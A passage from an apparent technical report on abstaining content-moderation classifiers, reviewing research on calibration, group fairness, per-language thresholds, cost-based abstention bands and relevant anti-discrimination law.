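Jones and colleagues used a third comparison, which they call the group-agnostic reference. It keeps as many right and wrong answers as the real threshold does, but picks them at random from all the model's answers, regardless of group. If the two groups are the same size, the threshold keeps 53% of all right answers and 19% of all wrong ones. Applying those shares to the group with a mean of 0.5 gives an accuracy of 86%, but the group's actual accuracy is 82%. The other group would get 94% but actually gets 96%. The confidence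 threshold therefore gives the better-served group more than an even share of the benefit, even though the accuracy gap in percentage points has narrowed.

Nobody could deploy the reference, because it requires knowing which answers are right. It is used to separate the effect of abstention from the gap between groups that existed before. On all five datasets, the real model did worse than the reference on the worst group.

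The reference is hard to beat for a group that starts with a much higher error rate. As the threshold rises from zero, the classifier first abstains on items with margins near zero. For the worse-served group to match the reference, the ratio of its density near zero to the other group's must be at least the ratio of their error rates. In the example, the worse-served group's error rate is 1.9 times the other group's, but its density at zero is only 1.5 times as high.

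Sahoo and colleagues replicated part of this finding on one dataset but not on another. They used three models that match images to text descriptions, and measured confidence as the difference between the scores of the two most likely classes. On Waterbirds, the worst group's error was clearly above the reference in five of six tests, including one where it was 28.1% against 22.7%. On NICO++, a collection of 60 kinds of object in six settings, no model's worst group was clearly above the reference. An operator should therefore test for this harm rather than assume it.

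They also tried using the raw score of the most likely class as the confidence. On Waterbirds, this narrowed the gap between the group with the lowest decision rate and the overall rate from 13–22 points to 4–6 points, but raised overall error by about two points. On NICO++, it added 5.4 to 6.6 points to the error in the worst setting. Adding random noise to the confidence also evens out decision rates but increases errors, so they recommend comparing any such fix with added noise, a test that one of their models on NICO++ failed.

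### A toxicity classifier that abstains

In a more detailed test, Surana (2026), *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT, a small language model, as a safety classifier on 160,000 comments from CivilComments and tested it on 20,000 others, of which 18,217 mentioned no identity group. The four right-hand columns give the difference, in percentage points, between the error rate on comments that mention each identity and the rate on comments that mention none.

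| Decision rate | Error on all comments | White | Muslim | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | +19.9 | +9.3 | +3.6 | +5.1 |
| 90% | 2.41% | +13.1 | +2.2 | +2.0 | +0.9 |
| 80% | 1.26% | +13.5 | +0.8 | +1.1 | −0.2 |
| 70% | 0.75% | +11.4 | +3.7 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

Abstention nearly closed the gap for comments that mention women or men, but not for those that mention white people. For the latter, Surana gives an error rate of at least 14% at every decision rate, while the table implies about 12% at a decision rate of 70%. The two figures may be based on different definitions of the decision rate, one within the group and the other over all comments. Either way, the group's error rate is at least 15 times the overall error rate.

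The test set had only 276 comments that mention white people. If the model decided 70% of them, an error rate of 14% means 27 mistakes in 193 comments, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 20%. So some error remains, but its size is uncertain. The smaller changes in the table mean little. For comments that mention Muslims, for example, the last two rows differ by about five comments.

Surana attributes the remaining errors to high confidence and illustrates them with acceptable comments that the model classified as toxic, such as "His skin is white like the Clintons", which scored 0.91. But only 0.5% of the acceptable comments about white people scored above 0.9, which in a group this small is a single comment. The model was wrong on about 5% of the comments that dropped out between decision rates of 80% and 70%. Because the model is so well calibrated overall, this suggests that the confidence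 cut-off at 70% was around 0.95. If that cut-off applied to all comments, hardly any false positives could have passed it, and most of the remaining errors must be toxic comments that the model confidently classified as acceptable. Raising the threshold for blocking would not correct those errors, so false positives and missed toxic comments need separate curves.

Surana also found that calibration was good overall but worse for some groups. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the difference between each bin's confidence and its accuracy. ECE was 1.3 points overall, but 3.9 for comments that mention women, 8.7 for those that mention white people and 14.4 for those that mention Jewish people. Small samples inflate ECE, though. With 83 comments about Jewish people spread over 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would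 show a sizeable error.

Temperature scaling, one of two simple repairs that failed, divides a model's raw outputs by one constant, chosen on held-out data, to make all its probabilities more or less extreme. The best constant was 1, which changes nothing. No other constant could have improved the curves either, because in a task with two labels, scaling doesn't change how items rank by confidence.

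Surana also set separate cut-offs between toxic and acceptable for comments about several identities. The gap fell from 19.9 points to 19.7 for comments about white people and grew from 9.3 to 11.2 for comments about Muslims. Each cut-off was based on a few hundred examples at most, and none created an abstention band, so the result doesn't rule out that separate thresholds could help larger groups.

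### Retraining can repair abstention or break it

Abstention tends to preserve an existing gap between groups, so Jones and colleagues first tried to close the gap with group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO). This training method keeps shifting weight to the groups with the highest loss, so that the model minimises the worst group's loss instead of the average. It closed the gap, and the worst group then gained about as much from abstention as under the reference, with small shortfalls on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Surana tried the same method and got the opposite result.

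| | Jones and colleagues | Surana |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Five datasets, including 448,000 comments from CivilComments | 200,000 comments from CivilComments |
| Model for comments | BERT | DistilBERT |
| Groups of comments | Four | Each identity, split into toxic and non-toxic |
| Effect of abstaining more under Group DRO | Accuracy rises in almost all groups, but slowly in two groups of comments | Overall error rises |

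These results may not conflict, because Surana's training run seems not to have protected the small groups. Comments that mention no identity kept 83% of the weight, not far below their 91% share of the test data. The run also raised the toxicity scores of most acceptable comments about the identities Surana examined. If all scores shift towards "toxic", their distance from 0.5 no longer reflects the chance of an error. Temperature scaling can't correct such a shift, because it only moves scores closer to 0.5 or further from it. That would explain why it failed here too.

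Jones and colleagues tested larger groups and more kinds of model than Surana, and their broader evidence shows that Group DRO can make abstention work. Surana tested only one small model, on groups with as few as 83 test comments, but the result still suggests that the method can fail when an operator applies it to many small groups.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Debiased Models* (Kuzmin, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2023) tested seven other methods for reducing bias. The tasks included judging the sentiment of tweets in African American and standard English, and identifying professions from short biographies of men and women. When the test data had the same imbalances as the training data, fairer models were generally worse at abstaining. On the biographies, two methods reduced accuracy by only 0.9% and 1.5% in relative terms, but increased the area under the error curve, where lower is better,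 by more than 25% and 34%. On balanced test data, several methods did no harm on the biographies, and all of them improved both accuracy and abstention on the tweets. Whether a retrained model seems better or worse can therefore depend on the mix of groups in the test data.

Kuzmin and colleagues got the best compromise by giving more weight to under-represented combinations of group and label. Surana tried a similar reweighting, which made the model better at scoring acceptable comments about an identity below toxic comments about other things. But it also increased the share of acceptable comments about white people scoring above 0.9, from 0.5% to 10.4%. A system that blocks only at high confidence would have removed those comments automatically. Operators therefore have to redraw the curves after every retraining, even if accuracy has improved.

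### Whether confidence is informative in each language

When a classifier is overconfident throughout a language, a stricter threshold restores accuracy. But no threshold helps much if its confidence fails to separate correct answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of this separation is AUROC (also called AUC), which here is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one.

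In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 "decision models", language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each option so that a guardrail or other program can apply a threshold. The tasks, which included content safety, used the same items in English and 13 other languages. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points outside English, but confidence fell by only 1.8 points.

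The team then set each model's threshold to give 95% accuracy in English and applied it unchanged to the other languages. Accuracy on the items the models decided was 93.6% in German, 92.4% in Arabic, 90.6% in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil. The models abstained more in Tamil, deciding 80% of items instead of 85%, but their error rate on those items was still twice the English rate.

Separate thresholds for each language could restore 95% accuracy, but the decision rate fell to 73% on average and to 60% in Tamil. The Tamil rate fell this far partly because confidence separates right from wrong decisions less well in Tamil, with an AUROC of 85.3%, against 89.5% for the same items in English. Setting these thresholds also requires labelled data. Accuracy on new items reached 93.7% with 50 labelled items per language and 94.9% with 500.

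Safety tasks were among the worst affected: accuracy fell 4.3 points, while confidence fell only 1.3. In Swahili, overconfidence on safety tasks grew by 11.6 points compared with English. The Tamil results looked much better, but this may be because a language model had translated the Tamil toxicity items, while people had translated the Swahili ones. In a separate comparison on two other tasks, models scored higher on a language model's translations than on human translations of the same items in all 23 cases. An operator who has a language model translate an English test set will probably underestimate the problem.

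Abstention is still useful at an AUROC of 85%, but older models scored far lower in some languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested general-purpose models on exam questions. In languages with little training data, the AUROC was 62% for Mistral, 60% for Qwen 2.5, 57% for DeepSeek and 51% for Phi. Abstaining on Phi's least confident answers in those languages would have been little better than discarding answers at random.

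How confidence is computed also matters. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (Khallaf and Sharoff, 2026) compared nine methods for classifiers that tell simple sentences from complex ones in seven languages. In the five languages with training data, abstaining on the 10% of items with the lowest predicted probability raised F1 from 0.81 to 0.85, although the gains were smaller in Hindi. In Catalan and Spanish, which had no training data, the gains were smaller and less stable, and some methods made the results worse.

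Monte Carlo dropout, the method that held up best in that study, runs the model many times with random parts switched off and checks how much the answers vary. Its 20 runs took about 13 times as long as using the model's ordinary probability, a serious drawback for a classifier that screens every message. The Catalan and Spanish texts also came from different kinds of source than the training data, so we can't tell how much of the decline was due to language. Sentence complexity is also easier to label than harm, so the methods might rank differently for moderation.

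### Overconfident guard models

Guard models rarely give low confidence scores, so a rule that abstains when confidence is low would seldom apply. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of these models. Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with a confidence between 90% and 100%. The lowest average ECE of any model was 14.4 points on users' prompts and 11.4 on chatbots' responses. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, WildGuard had a high F1 of 92.8 but an ECE of 34.9 points.

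Newer models have improved, but the problem remains. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured an average ECE of 13.8 points for Qwen3Guard and 8.8 for their own model, LLaDA-Guard. Most guard models predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard instead hides parts of the text, tries to reconstruct them under each label, and picks the label that makes the actual text more likely. Its verdict depends on the whole text, so one alarming phrase has less influence.

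Lek and colleagues also report the share of all items that a model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. This share is more useful than ECE to an operator whose classifier will abstain, because it measures how many errors a 90% confidence threshold would let through. Both studies used mostly English benchmarks, so an operator still has to compute this share for each language and group.

### Correct decisions with low confidence

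A group can also lose out when the classifier abstains on items it would have judged correctly. In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in 11 hate speech classifiers. They grouped the annotators who had labelled the texts into white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women. Some classifiers predicted the labels of minority annotators accurately but with low confidence. This problem would show up in the group's decision rate but not in an error table. Sargeant and colleagues also warn that abstention can widen disparities where uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups.

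The method borrows an idea from conformal prediction, which is to score how well a prediction fits a label. For each text, the team scored the classifier's probabilities against one annotator's label and against the majority label, then took the difference. With two labels, the difference is zero if the annotator agrees with the majority. Otherwise it is 1 − 2p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the annotator's label. If p is 0.2, the difference is +0.6, and the classifier gives the majority label a much higher probability. If p is 0.7, the difference is −0.4, and the annotator's label has the higher probability.

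One of the team's two bias measures counts only how often this difference is positive, zero or negative in each group. With two labels, the sign depends only on which label the classifier prefers, so this measure does not reflect the classifier's confidence. The other measure keeps the size of the differences, clusters annotators with similar patterns, and tests whether the clusters differ in gender and ethnicity. Both can show whose judgements a classifier reflects, but neither measures how often it would abstain on posts by or about those people, so the operator still needs the decision-rate curve.

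### What to do about each kind of curve

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) traces the shortfall of an abstaining classifier to five sources: inherently ambiguous items, a model too weak for the task, confidence scores that don't reliably rank errors below correct predictions, too little data, and changes after deployment. A wider abstention band sends more ambiguous items to someone who may judge them better, but it does little for a group whose errors the confidence scores rank badly.

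The saved scores show which problem a group has. In the earlier table, the classifier wrongly flagged 48 of 400 acceptable posts in Moroccan Arabic and 72 of 400 acceptable English posts that mention gay people. Suppose the classifier used a single threshold of 0.5 and the operator now introduces an abstention band from 0.3 to 0.9.

| | Moroccan Arabic | English posts that mention gay people |
|---|---|---|
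| False positives without abstention | 48 | 72 |
| Scored 0.5 to 0.9, now sent to the fallback | 40 | 22 |
| Scored above 0.9, still blocked | 8 | 50 |

The abstention band catches five of every six false positives in Moroccan Arabic, but the operator still has to test whether the fallback handles them well. Among posts that mention gay people, the band misses more than two-thirds of the false positives. The operator could raise the band's upper edge to 0.97, but if that catches only ten more false positives along with 60 posts that the classifier had correctly blocked, most of the posts added to the fallback will be abuse.

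No practical abstention rule catches confident errors like these, and reviewers who see only abstained items will never find them. Reviewers also need a random sample of the group's confident decisions, both blocked and allowed. The operator should check the labels before retraining the model. When Jones and colleagues inspected the 20 most confident examples from two MultiNLI groups whose accuracy had dropped at very low decision rates, 17 had the wrong label. If the sampled errors' labels are right, the operator can add those errors to the training data, together with acceptable posts that use the same words.

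## Choosing between one threshold and several

An operator can calculate the edges of an abstention band from the losses it assigns to a miss (*m*), a false alarm (*f*) and a review (*r*). Only their ratios matter, so the operator can set *r* to 1 and express *m* and *f* as multiples of it.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that a post violates the policy, and suppose for now that reviewers never make mistakes. The expected loss is then *pm* for allowing the post, (1 − *p*)*f* for blocking it, and *r* for reviewing it. To minimize this loss, the system should allow the post when *p* is below *r*/*m*, block it when *p* is above 1 − *r*/*f*, and send it to review in between.

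C. K. Chow published the original version of this rule in 1957, for machines that read printed characters. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the textbook form, in which either error has a loss of 1, abstaining has a loss of *c*, and the classifier abstains when *p* lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. In moderation, the two errors rarely have equal losses, so the abstention band is usually not centered on 0.5.

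Suppose a miss has a loss of 10, a false alarm 4 and a review 1. A post with a 40% chance of being a violation has an expected loss of 4 if allowed, 2.4 if blocked and 1 if reviewed, so it goes to a reviewer. The same is true of any post with a chance between 10% and 75%. If a review has a loss of 2, that range shrinks to 20–50%.

Reviewer errors also narrow the range of *p* in which review is the best choice. If reviewers are wrong with probability *q*, the expected loss from review is *r* + *q*[*pm* + (1 − *p*)*f*]. With *r* = 1 and *q* = 20%, that is 1.8 + 1.2*p*, which is lower than the loss from allowing (10*p*) only when *p* is above about 0.20, and lower than the loss from blocking (4 − 4*p*) only when *p* is below about 0.42.

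| Cost of a review | Reviewers' error rate | Allow below | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 32.5% or more | 0.29 | 0.29 |

In the last row, the band for abstaining is empty, and the best policy is a single threshold at *f*/(*m* + *f*). Scarce or weak reviewers are therefore a reason to abstain less. Even when the classifier seems unreliable, sending a post to a person is worthwhile only if the review improves on the classifier's verdict.

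Reviews take up reviewers' time and also delay decisions for users. *How do you feel?* (2023), on how users value a hate speech classifier's decisions, counts each abstention as a loss because of this delay. It also points out that a business sees mainly the cost of moderation, while users care more about exposure to hateful content. Suppose a post stays visible while it waits, and this adds 2 to the loss from a review if the post turns out to be a violation. With accurate reviewers, the band then runs from 0.125 to 0.50, because blocking at once has become more attractive. When the number of reviewers is fixed, the operator can raise *r* until the expected number of reviews fits their capacity.

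*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, which never happens in practice. But *Classification with Rejection* points out that the rule only requires knowing which side of each edge a post falls on. In the first example, the operator needs accurate probabilities around 0.10 and 0.75, but mistaking 0.3 for 0.6 doesn't change the decision because the classifier abstains at both values.

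### One pair of thresholds, different abstention rates

Neither *r*/*m* nor 1 − *r*/*f* depends on the group a post belongs to, so if the costs are the same everywhere and the scores are calibrated in every group, one pair of thresholds minimises the total cost. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) notes that a single threshold chosen this way is also the best one within each subgroup. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes using a single threshold as a form of equity, since everyone is judged by the same standard.

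The abstention rates can still differ widely. The following invented example has 10,000 user-reported posts in each of two languages, with perfectly calibrated scores and accurate reviewers.

| Score | Language A: posts (violating) | Language B: posts (violating) | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9,100 (455) | 6,000 (300) | Allow |
| 0.20 | 200 (40) | 1,600 (320) | Review |
| 0.60 | 200 (120) | 400 (240) | Review |
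| 0.80 | 0 | 800 (640) | Block |
| 0.95 | 500 (475) | 1,200 (1,140) | Block |
| Total | 10,000 (1,090) | 10,000 (2,640) | |

The same thresholds send 4% of posts in language A to reviewers and 20% in language B. The classifier is uncertain about more of the posts in B, and reviewing each of them costs less than guessing.

Casacuberta and Kanade (2025), in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*, proved a more general result about multicalibrated scores, which are calibrated within every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. A single such score is close to optimal for a whole family of loss functions, and the loss function alone determines the range in which to abstain. An operator that changes its estimate of *m* can therefore move the thresholds without retraining.

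They also propose a fairness standard that does not require equal rates. In each group, the classifier should abstain only slightly more often than the best abstaining classifier for that group from a fixed family. Language B could then have a higher abstention rate than A, but only to the extent that its posts are harder for that family of models. The theory assumes that the system can tell from an item which groups the item belongs to, and the experiments used synthetic data, so nobody has yet shown how well this works in moderation.

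### When the same score means different things

The argument for one pair of thresholds fails if a score of 0.75 means a 75% chance of a violation in English but not in Moroccan Arabic. Suppose the classifier is overconfident in Moroccan Arabic, as many models are outside English:

| Score | Violating, English | Violating, Moroccan Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 18% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 60% |
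| 0.90 | 90% | 75% |

With the English thresholds, the system blocks a Moroccan Arabic post that scores 0.76, although it has only about a 60% chance of being a violation. Blocking it has an expected loss of 1.6, compared with 1 for a review. To apply the same standard in both languages, the operator needs thresholds of 0.04 and 0.90 for Moroccan Arabic. Equivalently, it can convert each language's scores to observed frequencies and use 0.10 and 0.75 for both. Converting the scores is easier to explain and audit, because the policy is one pair of numbers and the corrections are based on measurement.

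The philosophical essay *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that miscalibrated scores amount to inappropriate thresholds, and so subject people to inappropriate differences in treatment. On this view, using one threshold when the same score means different things for different groups is itself unequal treatment.

Correcting the scores requires a way to recognise the group and enough labelled data. Surana's cut-offs for each identity failed, and they may have lacked that data. Recalibration also can't separate acceptable posts from real abuse that gets the same score. In the earlier example of posts that mention gay people, 86% of those scored between 0.90 and 0.97 were violations, so on traffic with a similar mix the cost rule would still block every post in that range, including the acceptable ones.

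### When reviewers or harms differ

Costs can differ between groups even when the scores are equally good. Suppose reviewers make mistakes on 5% of English posts and 20% of Moroccan Arabic posts. With the costs used above, the band runs from 0.12 to 0.65 for English and from 0.20 to 0.42 for Moroccan Arabic, so the operator should review fewer posts in the language with the weaker reviewers.

This is the right answer for today's reviewers, but the operator also chose whom to hire and how to train them. Poor reviewing in a language should not become a permanent reason to review less of it. The formula also shows the benefit of better reviewers. For a post in Moroccan Arabic with a 50% chance of being a violation, blocking has the lowest expected loss, at 2. If the reviewers were as good as the English ones, reviewing the post would have an expected loss of 1.35.

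The harm of an error can differ too. Incitement may be more dangerous in a language spoken in a country on the brink of ethnic violence, and a wrongful removal may matter more where people have few other places to publish. If a miss is given a weight of 20 instead of 10, the lower edge falls from 0.10 to 0.05. *How do you feel?* stresses that the value of a decision depends on the context, including whether hate speech is illegal in a jurisdiction.

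Differences in harm are harder to verify than differences in calibration or reviewer accuracy, because an operator can't estimate *m* from a labelled sample. It could justify almost any threshold by adjusting *m*. The operator should therefore record its reason for using a different value of *m*, tie that value to a situation such as an election or a conflict where possible, and set a date to reconsider it.

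### Fairness requirements that conflict

An operator might also decide that some form of equality matters more than the lowest total cost. The operator could require equal abstention rates, equal selective error, equal false-positive rates (the share of all acceptable posts that the system blocks), or that abstention not raise any group's error rate. Here is what happens when the operator of the two-language system tries to meet each equality in turn.

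| Policy | Abstention rate, A / B | Selective error, A / B | False-positive rate, A / B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same thresholds, 0.10 and 0.75 | 4% / 20% | 5.0% / 6.5% | 0.3% / 3.0% | 10,930 |
| Equal abstention: allow B's posts scored 0.20 | 4% / 4% | 5.0% / 8.8% | 0.3% / 3.0% | 12,530 |
| Equal selective error: also review B's posts scored 0.80 | 4% / 28% | 5.0% / 5.0% | 0.3% / 0.8% | 11,090 |
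| Equal false-positive rates: block A's posts scored 0.20 or more | 0% / 20% | 7.2% / 6.5% | 3.0% / 3.0% | 11,490 |

Equalizing any one of the three measures makes the other two unequal. Equal abstention leaves up the most violating posts, with 320 more in language B. Equal selective error leaves up only 160 more than the common thresholds, but it widens the gap in abstention. Without abstention, the error rates would be 6.0% in A and 10.0% in B, so equal selective error also breaks the no-harm guarantee for language A.

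Part of the conflict is mathematical. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that calibrated scores generally can't also give the acceptable items in two groups the same average score, and the violating items too. Let *b* be the share of items in a group that are violations, *x* the average score of the acceptable items and *y* that of the violating ones. Calibration means that the average score of the whole group equals *b*, so

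(1 − *b*)*x* + *by* = *b*

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, *b* must be the same too, unless the classifier is perfect (*x* = 0 and *y* = 1). In the example, 11% of posts in A and 26% in B are violations, and acceptable posts score 0.06 on average in A but 0.11 in B. People who post acceptable things in B are closer to being blocked because other people in B break the rules more often.

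*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) also notes that a threshold shared by all groups typically can't satisfy the standard fairness criteria. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, found that abstaining lowered overall error but did not make predictions more balanced between demographic groups. Methods that never abstained did best on five of its six fairness measures. Any fairness requirement also needs a limit on abstention, because a model could otherwise meet it by abstaining on almost every input.

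Whether to limit gaps in abstention rates or cap each group's error rates depends on who bears the abstentions and errors. If the fallback blocks posts by default, groups with higher abstention rates have more of their posts censored this way, so the operator has reason to limit the gap. If the fallback is a quick and accurate review, there is little reason to equalize abstention rates, and capping each group's error rates makes more sense.

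### Methods that build fairness into abstention

Existing methods for meeting such requirements differ in what they equalise and in whether they change the classifier or only its decisions.

**Calibrating every group during training.** In *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021) aim to learn features that already contain everything a group label could add about the true answer. Such features make it possible to calibrate the scores in every group. They proved that raising a confidence threshold on calibrated scores increases accuracy and precision (the share of flagged items that are violations) in every group. Because calibrated confidence matches accuracy, the first items to drop out are those the classifier gets wrong most often. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) proves a similar result for models that predict a number instead of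 a label.

To learn these features, the method trains a small classifier for each group on top of a shared model. For each example, it then compares how well the classifier for that example's group and the classifier for a randomly chosen group predict the label. The difference becomes a penalty on the shared model, which pushes it towards features on which all the group classifiers agree.

The team tested this on CivilComments, comparing comments that mention Christianity with those that don't. Averaged over all decision rates, the gap in precision between the two groups fell from 2.6 points with ordinary training to 1.0, and average accuracy rose from 88.8% to 94.3%. Group DRO did almost as well, with a gap of 1.3 points and accuracy of 94.4%. On census data that the team had deliberately made unbalanced, the gap fell from 22 points to 2.1, but accuracy also fell, from 93.1% to 88.7%. Precision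 doesn't measure misses, so an operator using this method still has to check them separately.

**Fixing each group's abstention rate.** In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) derive the best classifier that abstains at a set rate in each group and gives positive verdicts at the same rate in every group. It uses a separate abstention band for each group and can be added to an existing model. Equal positive rates suit hiring or lending better than moderation. In the two-language example, they would require blocking the same share of posts in both languages, although B has more than twice as many violations. Schreuder and Chzhen also caution that the fallback has to be accurate and fair, since their guarantee covers only the classifier's own decisions.

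*Fair Classifiers That Abstain Without Harm* (Yin, Ton and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets the operator limit the gap between groups, each group's abstention rate, and each group's error rate, which may not exceed the group's error rate without abstention. An optimisation program uses the true labels of the training data to decide, for each item, whether to keep the model's prediction, reverse it or abstain. New items have no true labels, so the method trains two neural networks to imitate the program's decisions.

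The method can show in advance whether the limits are compatible. Suppose the share of members who deserve a favourable verdict is 30 percentage points higher in one group than in another, and the model errs on 10% of each group. Keeping the gap in favourable verdicts within 5 points without adding errors requires abstaining on at least 5.6% of the group with the higher share. If the permitted gap is 10 points, no abstention is necessary. Yin and colleagues also found that requiring similar abstention rates across groups increases overall error.

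The no-harm guarantee holds exactly only on the training data. On new data, the imitating networks sometimes slightly reduce a group's accuracy. The experiments used census, criminal justice and law school records, so they don't show how well the method would work on text.

**Abstaining on suspicious verdicts.** The methods above act on scores and rates. IFAC (Interpretable and Fair Abstaining Classifier), which Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) present in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, also abstains when a confident verdict looks discriminatory, and gives the reviewer a reason. It works in four steps:

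1. Train any classifier that outputs probabilities.
2. Run it on held-out data and search for subgroups that it treats differently. If it predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree, say, but for only 40% of other people with one, the rule joins a list of suspicious patterns. The difference must be statistically significant and large enough to change the usual verdict.
3. When a new case matches a pattern, find the ten most similar people in a favoured reference group, such as white men, and the ten most similar people outside it. If favourable outcomes are more than 30 points more common in the reference group, mark the verdict as unfair.
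4. Combine this check with the classifier's confidence, using one threshold for fair verdicts and another for unfair ones.

| | Confident | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict passes the fairness check | Keep it | Abstain |
| Verdict fails the fairness check | Abstain | Reverse it |

On US income data, ordinary abstention raised a random forest's accuracy from 78% to 83%, but it lowered the false-negative rate only for white men and raised it for other groups. The largest gap in that rate, between white men and Black women, reached 40 points. IFAC cut the largest gap to 20 points, with an accuracy of 80%. On criminal records from Wisconsin, both kinds of abstention reached 65% accuracy, and IFAC had a weaker effect on the gaps.

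The explanations are the most useful part for a reviewer. In one case, IFAC flagged a low-income prediction for a Black woman in management because similar white men mostly had high incomes. The reviewer could see that many of those men worked longer hours and had more education, which might justify the prediction. In a second case, the men worked the same hours and had the same education, so the prediction looked like discrimination.

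IFAC relies on columns such as education and occupation, which posts don't have. A natural equivalent for text is to swap the identity term, as Hartmann and colleagues did, and abstain if the verdict changes. This would catch some errors that a confidence threshold misses. But a moderation system should not copy IFAC's step of reversing low-confidence verdicts, because a reversal can put a threat back online or remove an acceptable post without human review.

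### Levelling down

A classifier can equalize acceptance rates by making the better-served group worse off. Yin and colleagues illustrate their method with two groups whose acceptance rates are 30% and 70%. The permitted gap is 10 points, and the classifier may abstain on 10% of each group. Abstaining on accepted members of the second group lowers its rate to 60%, and rejecting another 20% of the group who had been accepted lowers it to 40%. The gap is now within the limit, but the first group's rate is still 30%. They left accuracy out of this example for simplicity, and their full method includes the no-harm limit to guard against such results.

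The last policy in the two-language table does the same thing. It blocks 240 more acceptable posts in language A without benefiting any speaker of language B. Reviewing all of B's posts scored 0.80 and two-thirds of those scored 0.95 would instead bring B up to A's standard, but it would cost 800 more than the common thresholds, compared with 560 more for levelling down. The lowest-cost way to equalise false-positive rates adds only about 230. It reviews B's posts scored 0.80, but it also blocks about 120 of A's posts scored 0.60 without review, so it still leaves language A somewhat worse off.

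A no-harm limit wouldn't prevent levelling down either, because A's selective error would be 5.4%, worse than under the common thresholds but still better than the 6.0% without abstention. To rule it out, the operator has to compare each group's error with what it would be under the best policy available, or set a maximum error rate for every group and drop the demand for equality.

When a fixed team of reviewers shifts time from language A to language B, speakers of A lose something but speakers of B gain, so the move isn't levelling down. The operator can defend it if the errors it prevents are worse than those it causes.

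### Treating groups differently on purpose

Another objection to separate thresholds is that two posts with the same score should get the same treatment, whatever their language or subject. *Fairness in machine learning* replies that equal scores may not mean equal risks. This reply is strong when the operator has measured the miscalibration and corrects only that. It does not support an operator whose scores are already calibrated and who wants different thresholds to equalise some rate across groups. That operator knowingly applies different standards of evidence to different groups, and has to argue that the equality is worth it.

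Sargeant and colleagues explain that the UK's Equality Act applies to social media as a service to the public. The Act protects characteristics including race, religion, sex and sexual orientation, but not language. British courts have traditionally treated the use of a proxy as direct discrimination only if the proxy corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic. Moroccan Arabic probably doesn't, since people of several ethnic groups speak it. Someone challenging a separate threshold for it would therefore more likely have to show indirect discrimination, which an operator can try to justify. A threshold that applies because the system has inferred that an author is gay would be much harder to defend.

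To justify indirect discrimination, the operator must show that its rule is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim and that it could not achieve that aim with a less discriminatory alternative. Sargeant and colleagues expect abstention to fail this test, because the operator could instead show the reviewer the model's verdict with a warning that its confidence is low. But they assume that a person makes every final decision, so their analysis doesn't directly apply to a platform where the classifier decides most posts alone. They also cite the view that the modeller is legally responsible for uncertainty that comes from modelling and estimation. On that view, an operator that abstains often in a language because it never collected enough data would have a weaker defence than one that abstains because the posts themselves are ambiguous.

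European Union law treats language and ethnicity differently, although Article 21 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination on either ground. The Charter binds EU institutions and member states applying EU law. It reaches platforms mainly through Article 14 of the Digital Services Act, which requires them to enforce their rules objectively and proportionately, with due regard to users' fundamental rights. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 applies more directly to companies that offer services to the public, but it covers racial and ethnic origin, not language. A language-specific threshold could still be indirect discrimination under the directive if it puts an ethnic group at a disadvantage without objective justification.

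In the United States, Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour, religion or national origin in places of public accommodation. It lists hotels, restaurants and theatres, so whether it covers websites is doubtful. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects platforms from many claims over the content they remove. In 2015 a federal court in California relied on Section 230 to dismiss a Title II claim by the group Sikhs for Justice, whose page Facebook had blocked in India.

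Organisations that receive federal money, such as many universities and hospitals, are also subject to Title VI of the same act, which covers race, colour and national origin. Language can matter under Title VI as a sign of national origin. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled against a school district that had left Chinese-speaking pupils without help in English. But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a case about a driving test offered only in English, the Court held that private plaintiffs can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination. A threshold set explicitly by race or national origin is easier to attack as intentional discrimination than a correction for measured errors in a language.

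None of these laws mentions classifier thresholds, and they leave much for the courts to decide. An operator has the strongest legal position if it corrects scores by language, applies one probability threshold to the corrected scores, and keeps the calibration data that shows why each correction was needed.

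## Setting thresholds with a guarantee for each group

Thresholds that work well on labelled test posts may work less well on new ones. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set thresholds that keep errors on new posts within a chosen limit, however good the classifier is. The basic method guarantees this limit only on average over all traffic, so an operator who wants it to hold for each language or dialect has to adapt the method.

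### From a quantile to an abstention band

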